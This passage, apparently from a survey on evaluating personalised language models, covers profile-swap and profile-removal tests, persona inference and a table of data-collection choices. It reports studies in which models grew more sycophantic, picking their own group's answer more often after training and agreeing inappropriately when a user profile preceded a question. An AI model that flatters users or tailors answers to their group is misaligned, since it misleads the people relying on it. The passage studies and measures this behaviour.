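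A large S isn't necessarily good, since a model that exaggerates the difference between groups might have an S of 4. To find out what S should be, researchers need labels from both kinds of user on the same pair of responses, which shared prompts provide but self-written conversations rarely do. The test should also include pairs on which the groups agree, where S should be close to zero, and profiles that differ only in something irrelevant to the question.

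*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* makes a similar comparison with separate models for each group. On questions where the most common answer differs between groups, it measures how often a model picks its own group's answer and how often a model trained for another group picks that same answer. Both rates were 29.1% before training. After direct preference optimisation, the first rose to 40.6%, still under half, and the second fell to 28.0%. If training had merely made the models favour generally popular answers, both rates would have risen.

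Swapping one user's information for another's can also reveal effects that would look like personalisation if the information were only removed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. Including earlier conversations also increased it, even when they were with a different persona from the one asking the question. At least part of the conversations' effect therefore doesn't depend on whether the information fits the user.

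Existing preference pairs could provide more swap tests. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* uses language models to infer what kind of person would prefer the chosen response and what kind would prefer the rejected one. The two personas have opposite preferences about the same pair, so a model can't predict both preferences from the topic or general response quality alone. Personas inferred from rejected responses were harder tests of personalisation. But all these personas are a language model's guesses, so a model that shares its stereotypes could pass without understanding real users.

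### The choices compared

The table lists the main choices. The two tests can expose a shortcut a model has already learned, but they do not change what it learns.

| Choice | Shortcut it removes or exposes | Shortcut or fault it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges every prompt | Using the topic to predict who judged it | Recognising individual raters | Far fewer prompts for the same effort |
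| At least ten people judge each shared prompt | The same, if assignment is random | Topics in prompts that annotators write themselves | Small groups are often missing from a given prompt |
| Personal and divergent questions together | Exposes models that answer from the question alone | Personal questions still hint at the preferred response | Covers only the disagreements the researchers chose |
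| Reweighting by group and topic | Giving the group that asks most the most influence | Absent pairings and unrecorded differences between users | 1,000 comparisons are worth about 360 in a 90/10 split |
| Varied responses requested together | Treating groups as if they agreed | Tone or style that accompanies a value | Responses are less like the model's usual output |
| Refined personas, judged in both orders | Response order and inconsistent guesses about tastes | The judge's own tastes and stereotypes | Simulated users are more consistent than real ones |
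| Profile-removal test | Exposes accuracy that doesn't depend on the profile | Can't show whether the model uses the profile correctly | Usually requires training a second model |
| Profile-swap test | Exposes models that ignore the profile | Stereotypes that happen to predict the labels | Requires both kinds of user to judge the same responses |
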